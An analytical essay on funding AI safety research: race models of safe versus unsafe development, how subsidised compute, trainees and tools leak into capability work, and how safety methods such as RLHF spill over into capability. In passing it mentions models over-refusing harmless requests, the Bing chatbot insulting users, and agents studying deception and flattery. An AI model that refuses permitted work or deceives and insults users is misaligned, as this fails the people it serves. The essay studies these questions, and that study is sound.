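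Suppose unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast as safe development, and the prize is large. If the chance of disaster is above about 78 percent, developers tend to settle on safe development without help. Between about 33 and 78 percent, the group would do better if everyone developed safely, but developers tend to copy the unsafe winners. Below about 33 percent, the group does better by taking the risk.

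A safe developer can reward another safe developer by sharing staff or knowledge, which speeds up the recipient and slows down the giver. Developers that give such rewards tend to win out over unsafe ones when:

Chance of disaster > 1 − (1 + speed gained − speed lost)/(3 × speed of unsafe development)

In one example from Han and colleagues, the recipient of a reward gains 3 units of speed and the giver loses 1.5. When unsafe development has a speed of 1.5, this reward lowers the threshold from 78 to about 44 percent. If the giver loses as much speed as the recipient gains, the threshold does not change, so rewards work only when the recipient gains more than the giver loses.

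Developers that give rewards stay rare in the simulations, because developers do better if they are safe, accept rewards and give none. But even a few that give rewards help safe development spread. Punishing unsafe developers by slowing them down usually works better when the risk is high. When the risk is low, though, punishment can discourage risk-taking that would benefit the group, while rewards do not. Han and colleagues therefore prefer rewards when nobody yet knows how dangerous a technology is.

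An outside funder could reward safe developers so that developers don't have to reward one another at their own expense, for example by giving compute only to those that follow agreed safety practices. Han and colleagues do not model this case, and their assumptions may understate the danger of speed. In their model, a developer that follows the safety rules cannot cause a disaster at any speed, and a disaster hurts only the developer that took the risk. If fast progress is dangerous even when developers follow the best available practices, a reward that speeds them up could do harm.

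### Taking compute from customers or from capability research

If a developer does more safety research without buying more compute, it has to take the compute from something else. Gan compares using compute that serves customers with using compute from capability research. Customers get less service in the first case, but no advance in capability is delayed. Taking compute from capability research delays those advances, so customers wait longer for better models.

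If customers in Gan's reference case give up 11.5 percent of the value of their service during the most advanced stage of development, safety research rises from 5 to about 14.8 percent of compute and the customers' share falls from 45 to 35.2 percent.

At that point, an extra unit of safety compute reduces total danger by about 25 percent more if it is taken from capability research, because the extra time for safety research outweighs the extra months of exposure. The loss to customers depends on what happens to the compute used for capability research when the stage ends and the developer no longer needs it. If customers can then use it, any delay makes them wait longer for a large improvement in service.

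| Source of the extra safety compute | Loss to customers | Danger removed per unit of loss |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | 39.3 | 0.084 |
| Capability research, if customers can later use all the freed compute | 66.1 | 0.062 |
| Capability research, if customers can later use none of it | 37.1 | 0.111 |

The table measures losses on Gan's index of the value of service, and danger by adding up the monthly chance of catastrophe over the stage. The two sources are equally good if customers end up with 63.5 percent of all compute. Capability research is the better source if their share is lower, and customers are if it is higher.

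Taking compute from capability research also causes a smaller loss than taking it from customers if customers have already given up a lot, because each further cut hurts them more. The same can be true if capability research starts with a larger share of compute, since a small cut then causes less delay. In the model, this happens once capability research takes about 64 percent of compute. Gan argues that the developer whose accounts show at least 73 percent of compute spending going to uses other than paying customers is past that point. But the 73 percent also includes safety research and internal use, so capability research may take less than 64 percent at that company.

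At this level of sacrifice, it makes little difference to risk whether the compute comes from customers or from capability research. Taking compute only from customers, and using more of it for safety early in the stage, cuts the scenario's probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent. The best rule Gan tested that also cuts capability research lowers the probability by less than one additional percentage point. A funder with a fixed budget should therefore generally spend more of it early in the stage than late.

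Donated compute affects safety in much the same way as compute taken from customers, since neither slows capability research. In Gan's scenario, a funder could therefore achieve somewhat more by paying a developer to move compute from capability research to safety than by donating the same amount of new compute, provided the funder could check that the developer had moved it.

### A larger safety share without a speed limit

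*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) adds rivals to the same scenario. Three developers each choose what share of compute to put into capability research. The one that finishes first is more likely to win a large commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any of them destroys what all three have built.

A developer in this race accepts another month of delay only if the delay reduces total danger by at least:

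Nr + κ(N − 1)π

N is the number of developers, and r is the monthly discount rate, or how much they prefer earlier rewards. κ is how much a month's lead improves a developer's odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. Gan uses N = 3, r = 0.25 percent, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, which gives about 8.3 percent a month. If one rule set all three developers' speed to maximise their joint payoff, they would accept another month of delay for a 0.25 percent reduction in danger, because nobody would gain or lose a lead and they would count the whole danger instead of a third of it each.

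Gan then requires every developer to spend a fixed share of its compute on safety.

| Required safety share | Capability share that racing developers choose | Probability of catastrophe when racing | Probability under a common speed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50.0% | 75.0% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 58.9% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 75.0% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

When developers race, raising every developer's safety share to 25 percent cuts the modelled risk from 75 to 53.6 percent. Gan's equations give a risk of about 46 percent if the developers had kept capability research at 50 percent, but they speed up, which cancels roughly a quarter of that reduction. With the same safety share and a common speed rule, the risk is 4.1 percent.

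Developers respond similarly when safety research becomes more productive. If each month of safety research produced 25 percent more knowledge and developers kept the same speed, risk would fall from 75 to 63 percent. But they raise capability research to about 61 percent of compute, so risk falls only to 66 percent. Across the improvements that Gan tests, faster racing cancels between 26 and 34 percent of the safety gain, so most of the benefit remains.

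The model probably exaggerates how much developers can speed up, because serving customers adds nothing to a developer's payoff. A developer that puts 25 percent of its compute into safety and 75 percent into capability research has none left for customers. A real company needs revenue from customers to pay for its chips, so it would have less room to offset a larger safety share with more capability research.

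The 4.1 percent figure also depends on a very strict speed limit. With a 5 percent safety share, the common rule reduces capability research to 0.06 percent of compute and lengthens an 18-month stage to 69 months. If the rule can delay the end of the stage by at most 12 months, the risk is 47 percent instead of 5.8 percent. That is still much lower than 75 percent, but a government that expects a foreign rival to catch up within a year should not count on 5.8 percent.

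One developer cannot achieve much of this reduction alone. If it slows to the level the common rule sets, its rivals lower their capability share only from 50 to 35 percent, and the risk falls to 57 percent. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, covers safety controls and audits but not speed. In Gan's model, the accord could still lower risk by increasing safety effort, but it would not slow the race.

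All of these percentages come from an assumed scenario. The 18-month stage and the 75 percent risk are judgments from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumes that racing developers put half their compute into capability research and sets κ to produce that result. The rate at which safety research reduces danger is based on another judgment, that a system of outside safety assessments would cut the risk from 75 to 40 percent. If the risk at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, a common rule lowers it by 21 percentage points instead of 69.

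## Subsidized compute, people and tools that end up in capability work

The models of competition assume that developers use safety compute for safety research. In practice, some of it may go to capability work, and so may the people and software that a safety subsidy pays for. This leakage is the share d in the earlier formulas.

Suppose a laboratory receives a cluster of chips for testing whether models are honest. If it uses the cluster to make models faster instead, the compute has leaked. If it discovers a faster training method while running the honesty tests, that is a capability spillover. If the cluster frees up the laboratory's own machines and it moves capability work onto them, that is a result of fungibility. Only leakage would show up in a record of what the cluster ran.

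### Compute

Much safety research consists of training runs. A group might use donated credits to train an open-weight model to admit when it doesn't know an answer. The group's program gives the model questions, scores the replies and adjusts the model to raise the score. If someone replaces the honesty questions with programming problems, the same program trains the model to program better, on the same machines and at about the same cost.

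Leftover credits are probably a more common cause of leakage than fraud. A project with $50,000 in credits may need only $35,000, and few researchers will let the rest expire. If the team spends $10,000 of the leftover credits on a side project that speeds up models, d is 0.2, even though the funder received every experiment it was promised.

Granting bodies do most of their checking before the award, when reviewers choose among the experiments that applicants describe. Afterwards, a funder typically sees a progress report and the total hours used, which don't show what each run was for. A company that offers training as a service handles its users' data and may be able to tell more, but a provider of bare machines generally can't see what its customers are running.

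A funder of human researchers has other clues, such as their past papers and the colleagues who would notice a change of subject. An AI agent has no such history, and one person may supervise hundreds of its experiments while reading only summaries.

An AI agent that is good at alignment research would also be good at capability research, because both require writing training code, running experiments and judging the results. In an interview for The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, Ryan Kidd, who co-directs the large safety research training programme MATS, described the strategy that receives most of the AI safety field's resources. The strategy is to build AI systems that speed up alignment research more than they speed up capability research. The interviewer, Nathan Labenz, found this uncomfortably close to recursive self-improvement, in which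 AI systems build better AI systems.

AI agents can leave a full record of their instructions, code and results, which few human researchers do. A funder with the right to read those records could check an automated project more closely than it could an ordinary laboratory.

### A grant with no earmark

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy (2017), which later became Coefficient Giving, published its reasons for giving OpenAI $30 million over three years. OpenAI, then a non-profit, had first approached the funder about money for safety research, but Open Philanthropy proposed general support, which OpenAI could spend as it liked. In return, Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, would join OpenAI's board and oversee its safety and governance work with another board member.

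Open Philanthropy knew that most of OpenAI's work was on advancing the state of the art in AI. Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant was meant to reduce risk, but it was not earmarked, so OpenAI could spend it on capability research without breaking a promise. If OpenAI spent the grant the way it spent its other money, more than $15 million of it went to capability research.

The funder expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership rather than the money. It wanted to encourage alignment research inside a leading developer, learn how the field worked and make safety a more respectable subject. It also thought that if AI transformed the world within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence than groups that worked only on reducing risk.

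According to the grant page, OpenAI had "significant sources of revenue other than Open Philanthropy", so it would probably have done much of the same capability research without the grant. That limits the harm the money could have done, but it also means the money alone can't have given the funder much leverage. The case for the grant therefore depends on what Karnofsky achieved on the board. He served for a few years and left before OpenAI set up and then dissolved its Superalignment team, so those events are poor evidence about his influence. Nobody can observe how OpenAI would have developed with a different director.

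Open Philanthropy could also have spent the $30 million elsewhere. In *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, Hoffman objected that OpenAI drew attention and money away from groups working directly on alignment by presenting short-run capability work as a path to safe superintelligence. This objection holds even if the grant changed nothing at OpenAI. However, those groups were much smaller, and Open Philanthropy was reluctant to provide too large a share of any organisation's budget, so it might not have given them the whole sum.

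### Where trained researchers go

Training programmes now receive far more than OpenAI did. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026), by a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, reports that the funder's capacity-building team gave more than $150 million in 2025. The money supports courses, university groups, events and fellowships that bring people into work on AI risk. MATS is among the largest recipients. Critics worry that these programmes also train staff for capability teams.

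Four sources track what participants did after AI safety fellowships. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* reports a 2024 survey of people from the first four MATS programmes. In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Clay examined the online profiles of people from nine fellowships, including MATS. *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* covers a group about five months after they finished, and *Apply to MATS Summer 2026* gives a more recent total.

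| Source | People | In AI safety | In capability work, or possibly so |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS alumni survey | 72 respondents | 78% | 1.4% in capability work |
| Clay | 647 profiles | About 80% | About 4.5% at frontier developers, outside safety teams |
| MATS extension | 36 scholars | 61% full-time, 22% partly | Not given |
| MATS, 2026 | 446 fellows | About 80% | Not given |

The 1.4 percent is one person, and two more alumni reported capability work after MATS had closed the data. Counting them gives 3 out of 74, or about 4 percent. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* lists how the three described their jobs. Two worked at Anthropic, one of them on the pretraining team, which carries out the first and largest stage of training a model. The third described work on "AI safety-boosting startups", which may not be capability work.

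More than half of the alumni did not answer the survey, and those who had left safety research may have been less willing to reply. If 10 of the roughly 83 nonrespondents had gone into capability work, the share among all alumni would be about 8 percent.

In the discussion of *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, a participant speaking for MATS gave a similar, later figure, saying that its long-run career data showed eight alumni in safety jobs for every one in a capability job. If about 80 percent of alumni work in safety, roughly 10 percent work on capabilities, or about 45 of the 446.

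Clay's 4.5 percent is lower, but it leaves out capability work at smaller companies and includes programmes for policy staff and journalists, who are less likely to end up training models. Clay calls the 80 percent figure directional because it came from a quick analysis that used AI tools and no formal definition of safety work. For a technical programme, 10 percent is a more prudent assumption than 4.5 percent.

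### Safety jobs at developers

None of these figures counts a safety job at a developer as leakage. MATS alumni on developers' safety teams generally described themselves as working on alignment, though some also ticked the box for capability work. *Apply to MATS 9.0* reports a combined total of more than 200 alumni at a group of employers that includes Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, nonprofits and the UK AI Security Institute, so a funder cannot tell from it how many work for developers.

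Even an accurate job title can be a poor guide to what someone works on. Tan, a researcher, guessed in May 2026 that developers have a store of alignment findings they can never publish because the findings are too close to their commercial secrets about post-training, the later training that turns a raw model into a product. If so, someone on a safety team may spend much of their time improving the product.

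Careers advice can also make safety work harder to distinguish from capability work. 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that Coefficient Giving funds, has listed software engineering, product management and IT support jobs at OpenAI and Anthropic under AI safety. After a complaint, it removed one of them because the job looked more focused on capabilities than when it was first advertised.

People who defend working at AI developers argue that capability researchers take the dangers more seriously if they eat lunch every day with someone who is worried. Employees can also keep a record of ignored warnings and expose reckless conduct, which outsiders can't do. Jan Leike's complaint that the Superalignment team had struggled to get compute carried weight because he had led the team. But he published it as he was leaving, and critics doubt that many employees will risk their jobs to speak up. This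 kind of influence is plausible for senior safety staff but much less so for product engineers.

### What trainees would have done otherwise

A trainee who joins a capability team may have done so even without the programme. According to *How MATS addresses "mass movement building" concerns* (2023), the typical MATS scholar was already a graduate student in machine learning, computer science, mathematics or physics, and most scholars would have gone into AI anyway. If a trainee would have joined the capability team anyway, the team gains only the skills that the programme added.

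If 10 of a programme's 100 scholars go into capability research, the leaked share is 10 percent. The programme's net effect depends on how many would have gone there without it. If 30 would have, capability research has 20 fewer people, and if only 5 would have, it has 5 more. Nobody seems to have measured which case is closer to the truth, and Clay lists this among the open questions.

Coefficient Giving's own surveys can't show how often the people it supports move into capability research. In its 2023 survey, 60 percent of respondents named a programme that its capacity-building team was funding as one of the four main influences on their careers. That suggests the programmes can change careers. But the survey was aimed at people doing, or likely to do, useful work on catastrophic risks, so it would have missed most of those who had left for capability research.

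MATS tries to discourage people who mainly want a job in industry from applying. Its stipend was $4,800 a month in summer 2023, much less than a typical scholar could earn as an industry intern, and applicants must already know the main arguments about AI risk. Both measures help select applicants for motivation, but scholars can still change their minds later.

The harm from leakage also depends on how much each capability researcher matters. In 2023 MATS guessed that an additional typical scholar working on safety was worth 5 to 10 typical capability researchers, because many capability researchers work on things like image generation and safety has more easy problems left. With eight safety researchers for every capability researcher, the programme's gain is equivalent to 40 to 80 typical capability researchers, against a loss of one. A recruit to a frontier pretraining team is not typical,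 but would have to matter as much as 40 typical capability researchers to cancel the gain, even at the lower estimate.

One participant in the 2026 discussion defended MATS by arguing that it improves the ratio of capability researchers to safety researchers. If there are 10,000 capability researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, a programme that adds 500 to each group changes the ratio from 10:1 to 7:1. Like safety's share of research resources, this ratio is an easy standard to meet, because it can improve even if most graduates go into capability work.

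### Founders and the Mechanize case

Averages are a poor guide to the effect of founders, who can matter more than hundreds of employees. Another participant argued that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all grew, loosely, out of efforts to build a field around AI risk, and that those efforts had probably done more harm than good if the three companies count against them. The Coefficient Giving grantmaker replied that the same efforts should then get credit for the whole movement to prevent AI catastrophes, without which the world would face the same dangers less prepared. The grantmaker also pointed out that AI now attracts so much other money that new programmes can speed it up only slightly. The second reply is easier to accept because it doesn't require guessing how history would have gone.

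In April 2025 Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett left Epoch AI, a philanthropically funded institute that studies trends in AI, to start Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. Besiroglu had co-founded Epoch in 2022. The Decoder's *Mechanize is building digital offices to train AI agents* describes the company's product as simulated workplaces in which AI agents learn to do computer work, beginning with software development. Dyos (2025) reported the hostile reaction in *A tech founder is getting skewered online*.

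Some critics felt that safety money had trained people to speed up AI. Yet Epoch had produced the research that its donors paid for, and forecasters who worry about AI had relied on it. Critics also suspected that Mechanize would build on Epoch's evaluations, but they offered no evidence. Mechanize most clearly gained people from Epoch, who had several years of experience in measuring AI and a reputation for doing it well.

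The founders had openly doubted the usual arguments about AI risk for some time, so they might well have started a similar company without Epoch. Developers also want training environments badly enough that other suppliers would probably have met much of the demand. But Epoch had given the three founders a place to work together and made them known to possible investors and customers. The acceleration due to Epoch is therefore probably smaller than Mechanize's whole output, but it need not be zero.

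Grantees' views can also change while they are spending a grant. In early 2023 Epoch was raising money to last until September 2025. Its director, Jaime Sevilla, has said he started it to gather evidence about AI and its risks, and became more sceptical of the risks as he learned more. A donor who gave in 2023 because of Epoch's views at the time could have been supporting people with quite different views two years later.

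### Tools that developers can use

Safety funders also pay for evaluation suites (sets of tests for models), training environments and datasets. An environment for testing whether an agent deletes files without permission needs a simulated computer, a task and a program that grades the result. Training an agent by trial and error requires the same three parts, so a developer can change the grader to reward speed and use the environment to train a faster agent.

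Tests can improve models even if nobody trains on them. Imagine that a developer tries 20 changes to its training method and keeps the one with the best test score. If the true effects of the changes follow a normal distribution, the best of the 20 will on average be 1.87 standard deviations better than the mean. The developer can't see the true effects, only the scores, so on average it gets:

Gain from the chosen change = 1.87 × correlation between test score and true effect

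With a poor test, whose scores have a correlation of 0.3 with the true effects, the gain is 0.56 standard deviations. Raising the correlation to 0.9 triples the gain from the same experiments, to 1.68. The developer gets this benefit only if it can run the test on every candidate. It learns much less if an outside body keeps the test private and publishes one score for each finished model.

The same arithmetic applies to a test of honesty, so a developer could use a good test to make its models more honest, as long as the test doesn't merely track general ability.

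A published test is a public good, so unlike an hour of chip time, safety and capability researchers can both use it without leaving less for each other. If a test saves safety researchers 30 units of work and capability researchers 50, the benefit to capability research doesn't reduce the 30 units saved for safety. But the test makes the world safer only if a unit of safety research removes more than about 1.67 times as much danger as a unit of capability research adds.

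### FrontierMath

In November 2024 Epoch announced FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI models, without naming its main funder. In December OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25 percent, while other companies' models and its own earlier ones had scored less than 2 percent. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and that Epoch had kept this quiet until the day of the o3 announcement.

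Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later set out the terms. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems, and had access to the problems and solutions, except for the solutions to 50 problems that Epoch was still finalising. Epoch needed permission to name OpenAI publicly, which it requested before the November launch and received only shortly before the o3 announcement. The contract allowed Epoch to tell the mathematicians who wrote the problems that an AI company was paying, but many never learned this, so any of them who would have refused to help a developer had no chance to do so.

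In this case, the work and goodwill of people who believed they were helping to build an independent test may have ended up in capability work. OpenAI's money was not a diverted safety subsidy, because it was a developer's payment to a philanthropically funded institute. Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, apologised and said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. OpenAI staff have said that the company did not train o3 on them or use them to guide its development. If that is right, FrontierMath did not help to build o3, although OpenAI's access would have let it use the problems to choose between training methods.

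Epoch had approached several other possible funders before OpenAI, and the investor Nat Friedman had paid for a pilot. Without OpenAI, the full benchmark might have come later, been smaller or never appeared. OpenAI could have hired mathematicians itself, so Epoch's help may have made little difference to its models. But problems written in-house would have lacked Epoch's reputation for independence, which made the o3 score more convincing.

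FrontierMath only partly supports the argument, made by defenders of shared tools, that safety researchers benefit from them too. Epoch AI can test any company's models on the problems and publish the scores, which helps outsiders follow how fast AI is improving. But it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems or answers with anyone else. OpenAI could therefore run most of the benchmark whenever it wanted, while a university safety group without that permission could only read the published scores.

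## Safety research that also makes models more capable

A safety subsidy can speed up AI even if every chip and researcher stays on the intended work, because safety research can also make models more capable. Nobody seems to have measured this capability spillover (e in the earlier formulas) for the field as a whole.

"Capability" can mean what a model is able to do or how much people can get done with it. Suppose an assistant can book flights but often misreads which day its user wants to travel. Training it to follow instructions more closely adds no new ability, but it makes people willing to pay for the assistant. People who disagree about a project's capability spillover often disagree about whether to count this kind of gain.

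### How safety results reach capability work

Safety research adds to capabilities most directly when its methods make an existing model more useful. Safety training often teaches models to refuse harmless requests that look dangerous, such as a programmer's question about how to kill a process. *ReSI* (2026) presents a safety-training method that made two of four models better at answering such requests and the other two slightly worse. One of the improved models, a Qwen model, wrongly refused 1.2 percent of them, down from 4 percent. Its users would welcome that change whatever they thought about safety.

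Safety researchers may also find something that improves training itself. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) gives the example of self-supervised learning, in which a model learns from unlabelled data. It improves several measures of robustness and monitoring, but it also makes models more accurate and lets them learn from less data. Similarly, a better internal model of the world makes an AI agent more capable and also less likely to cause damage it did not foresee.

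A safety fix can also remove an obstacle to using or selling a system. A company is unlikely to let an agent manage its payroll if the agent sometimes deletes records. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) suggests that alignment difficulties may hold back capability development, because developers cannot make good use of systems they cannot control, either as products or as automated researchers.

The spillover from such a fix can exceed the cost of the research. Suppose a £5 million project produces a fix that a developer would otherwise have found six months later, and the fix earns the developer £40 million in those six months. If the developer spends a quarter of that on capability research, the project has added £10 million of capability research, so e is 2. Tests of the model's abilities before and after the fix might still show no change.

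Tools that automate alignment research are another route, since capability researchers can often use them too.

A funder who rejects every safety technique that also improves capability will tend to be left with methods that developers have less reason to use. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) points out that developers are more likely to adopt a technique with a low "safety tax", meaning one that is easy to implement and barely reduces capability. A technique that improves capability has a negative tax, so developers should be quickest to adopt it.

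### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The longest-running argument about spillover concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare a model's answers to the same question and say which they prefer. Developers train a second model to predict these preferences, then train the first to give answers that the second scores highly. Alignment researchers wanted this method because people can often recognise good behaviour they could not define in advance.

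In 2022 OpenAI reported using the method on its language model GPT-3 to produce models it called InstructGPT. People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, to those of the original GPT-3, which had about 135 times as many (175 billion). The smaller model had not learned more about the world, but its training had made it much better at doing what people asked.

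ChatGPT, also trained with human feedback, followed in November 2022 and had an estimated 100 million monthly users by January 2023. Critics in the AI safety community concluded that alignment researchers had helped start a commercial race. Christiano, who had helped lead the work on human feedback at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020, defended it in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023).

His main argument is that researchers need working versions of simple methods before they can make progress on harder problems. It is hard to persuade anyone that human feedback will fail in some subtle way if nobody has built a system that uses it. More ambitious proposals also need these methods. In debate, for example, two AI systems argue in front of a human judge, and training them requires a way to learn from the judge's expensive decisions.

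Christiano also thinks the acceleration was small, because developers could have got most of the commercial benefit by training models to imitate good answers, and would have adopted human feedback once it mattered to their business. He guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent while he was doing it, bringing powerful AI perhaps a few days closer. He added that holding back useful methods can backfire, because people then underestimate what AI can do and progress is more abrupt when they find out.

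Some critics feared that training models on human feedback would hide problems instead of solving them, since it rewards behaviour that looks good to the people judging it. Christiano accepts that a model can look good and still be bad. But researchers can also train models without human feedback, or with deliberately weak judges, and he expects these experiments to produce more realistic examples of the failures that worry critics.

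One critic replied that human feedback was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and estimated that ChatGPT led to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. Christiano attributed ChatGPT's effect to its free chat interface and to the public not having noticed how good language models already were. The critic put total investment in AI at $200 billion to $500 billion a year, so $10 billion was an increase of 2 to 5 percent. Christiano found that plausible and thought it might bring powerful AI one or two weeks closer. The critic estimated 8 to 16 weeks, arguing that investment prompted by ChatGPT was more likely to go to companies trying to build very general systems.

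A few weeks later, Microsoft's Bing chatbot began insulting its users. Outsiders guessed that Microsoft had trained it without human feedback, and the critic took its behavior as a sign that imitation was a poor substitute for such feedback. This is weak evidence, because nobody outside Microsoft knew how the chatbot had been trained. Its ability to search the web may also have contributed to the insults, as may worse training data.

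The more important disagreement is about additionality. If other researchers would soon have developed RLHF, then Christiano's team caused little of either the acceleration or the safety benefit. The critic complained that defenders of the work had claimed credit for the benefit while treating the acceleration as inevitable. Christiano replied that doing the work early, when the method had little commercial value, gave alignment researchers more time for the next problem.

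That answer depends on how well researchers used the extra time. Christiano concedes that most of the follow-up work did not succeed on models the size of GPT-3. He had expected debate and similar methods to show interesting results on models about a hundred times smaller than the methods turned out to need. Safety researchers could perhaps have left RLHF to product teams and worked on the problems it would not solve.

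Human feedback clearly had a large spillover, in that it made models much more useful. Whether it was worth developing depends on whether the head start it gave safety researchers outweighs roughly a few weeks of faster capability progress, and nobody has measured the value of that head start. The case gives funders little reason to avoid a method just because it makes models more useful, but good reason to ask what it will let safety researchers do next that they otherwise could not, and how soon.

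### Interpretability

Interpretability research might seem safer to fund, because knowing how a model works does not change the model. Its known spillovers into capabilities are small so far. During the arguments over RLHF, a defender of interpretability said he could not name a leading model that interpretability had made more accurate.

There are signs that this could change. In late 2022, "Hungry Hungry Hippos" introduced H3, a new architecture for language models, and tested its design on a task based on interpretability research into how models copy patterns from earlier in a text. The task helped show what older alternatives to the standard architecture were missing. The interpretability research therefore contributed to capability research, but only modestly, since H3 did not replace the standard architecture.

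Interpretability findings are also used in safety training. Researchers discovered in 2024 that a single direction in a model's internal activity largely controls whether it refuses a request, and AI agents have since used this finding to make models harder to trick into giving harmful answers. As researchers get better at changing specific behaviours by altering a model's internals, they become more likely to find ways of making models more accurate or cheaper to run. Interpretability may therefore have added little to capabilities so far partly because it has not been able to do much.

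### When AI agents do the alignment research

In 2026 AI agents began to produce alignment results that compare well with those of human researchers. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had agents work on training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. The problem is a stand-in for the future problem of people supervising systems more capable than themselves.

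Researchers score such methods by how much of a performance gap they close. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, and a score of 1 means it does as well as if it had been trained on correct answers. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* reports that two people working for seven days reached 0.23. AI agents reached 0.97 after five more days and a total of 800 hours of research, at a cost of about $18,000.

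This result already implies a capability spillover. If a developer can get almost the full performance of a strong model from weak supervision, it needs fewer expensive expert answers to train that model.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set agents to work on ten known problems, including deception, flattery and inventing facts. Teams of five agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, read the literature, proposed training methods and tried them on small models. Each attempt used one chip for about half an hour. An evaluator scored the results on safety tests, and the agents could see one another's scores and code.

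The best methods reduced all ten problems and still worked on a safety test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Human researchers had proposed ideas for seven of the problems, and the agents beat the best human idea on each, after 6.4 hours on average. The agents had an advantage, though, because they could try about 150 methods, while each person submitted an idea and could not revise it. An agent cost about $4 an hour and a human researcher $150.

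The same set-up could be used for capability research with different tests, and Chen and colleagues have published their code. But developers already use agents for much of their own research, so they have less to gain from a published system than a laboratory that doesn't have one.

Capability research may also be easier to automate. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) explain in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that capability researchers can usually measure what they are trying to improve, so they can train a model, test it, adjust the training and try again. Alignment researchers want to know whether a model would do something terrible in a situation they cannot safely create, so they must rely on indirect evidence and judge how much it proves. Human judgment about such questions is often wrong in systematic ways, and agents that learn from it will repeat the errors.

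Suppose agents can do 80 percent of the work in capability research and 40 percent of the work in alignment research, and they do their part ten times as fast as people. The remaining work takes as long as before. Then:

Speed-up = 1 ÷ (share left to people + share done by agents ÷ 10)

The same tool would make capability research about 3.6 times as fast and alignment research about 1.6 times as fast. If the two started at 94 and 6 units of progress a year, they would reach about 336 and 9.4. Safety's share of progress would fall from 6 percent to 2.7 percent, even though the tool had made alignment researchers much more productive.

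Chen and colleagues share part of this concern. Their agents could try hundreds of methods because each trial was short and had a clear score. Some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, so progress on them could be slower than progress on capability. Agents also can't measure their progress on a failure that has no test. A good new test for a rare kind of deception would therefore help automated alignment research a great deal, but would be much less useful for improving a model's mathematical ability.

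### Reporting both effects

Hendrycks and Mazeika propose that safety researchers measure how much each method they present improves a safety goal and how much it improves general capabilities, such as accuracy on ordinary tasks. A method deserves credit for safety only if it improves the balance between the two. They suggest that more cautious researchers look for methods that leave general capabilities almost unchanged.

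Hendrycks and Mazeika use the example of anomaly detection, which means noticing when an input is unlike anything a model saw in training. A system that detects an anomaly can stop and ask for help. They plot how well image-recognition models detect anomalies against how accurately those models classify ordinary pictures. More accurate models tend to detect anomalies better, so a researcher can improve detection by building a more accurate model, but the result is no safer than models of that accuracy usually are. Other methods improve detection without much change in accuracy.

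Suppose ordinary progress adds half a point of anomaly detection for each point of accuracy. The safety gain beyond what developers would get anyway is:

Extra safety gain = gain in detection − 0.5 × gain in accuracy

A method that adds 2 points of detection has an extra gain of 2 if accuracy stays the same, but zero if accuracy also rises by 4 points.

The same approach can help researchers choose a narrower goal. Making a model more truthful can mean giving it more accurate beliefs, making its confidence match how often it is right, or getting it to report what it believes. More accurate beliefs make a model more capable in general, so Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend working on the other two instead. They also distinguish between learning what users want from a product, which mostly makes the product cleverer, and learning about lasting human values.

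Many safety papers already include capability tests, but often only to check for losses. Chen and colleagues rejected a method if it clearly lowered a model's score in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. This check matters because it shows that developers can adopt the remaining methods without a clear loss in those areas. But a method that raised the scores would also have passed, so the check can't rule out a large capability spillover.

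*ReSI* reports changes in both directions. On one demanding test of knowledge and reasoning, the scores of three of the four models changed by −0.9 to +2.3 points. On an instruction-following test, all four lost between 1.3 and 2.1 points. These are single runs, so some of the differences may be chance. On a 200-question test, a score near 50 percent has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so a real gain of 2 points would be hard to detect. A spillover that small could still be worth a lot to a developer with hundreds of millions of users.

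Benchmarks also miss the spillover from safety work that removes an obstacle to selling a model. In the debate over RLHF, one side argued that making models honest has little spillover because honest models score no better on general tests. The other side pointed out that confident false statements keep companies from using AI in many products, so preventing them would be very valuable. Supporters of the benchmark approach agree that safety can increase sales, but think this effect is very small compared with that of working on capability directly. They are probably right about most projects but could be badly wrong about a few, as the £5 million example shows.

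### Three tests for a project

Suppose a project adds s units to safety and c units to capability, in a field that already has S units of safety and C units of capability. A funder could require that c is close to zero, that s is greater than c, or that s/c is greater than S/C, so that the project improves the existing balance. At 6 units of safety to 94 of capability, close to the split of research compute that Anthropic reported for one week in July, the tests give these results:

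| Safety added (s) | Capability added (c) | c near zero? | s greater than c? | s/c greater than 6/94? | Break-even harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Pass | Pass | Pass | No limit |
| 10 | 1 | Fail | Pass | Pass | 10 |
| 1 | 5 | Fail | Fail | Pass | 0.2 |
| 1 | 15 | Fail | Fail | Pass | 0.067 |
| 1 | 20 | Fail | Fail | Fail | 0.05 |

The last column shows how high the ratio of harm per unit of capability to benefit per unit of safety can be before the project makes the world more dangerous. If the true ratio is X, the project's net benefit is s − Xc.

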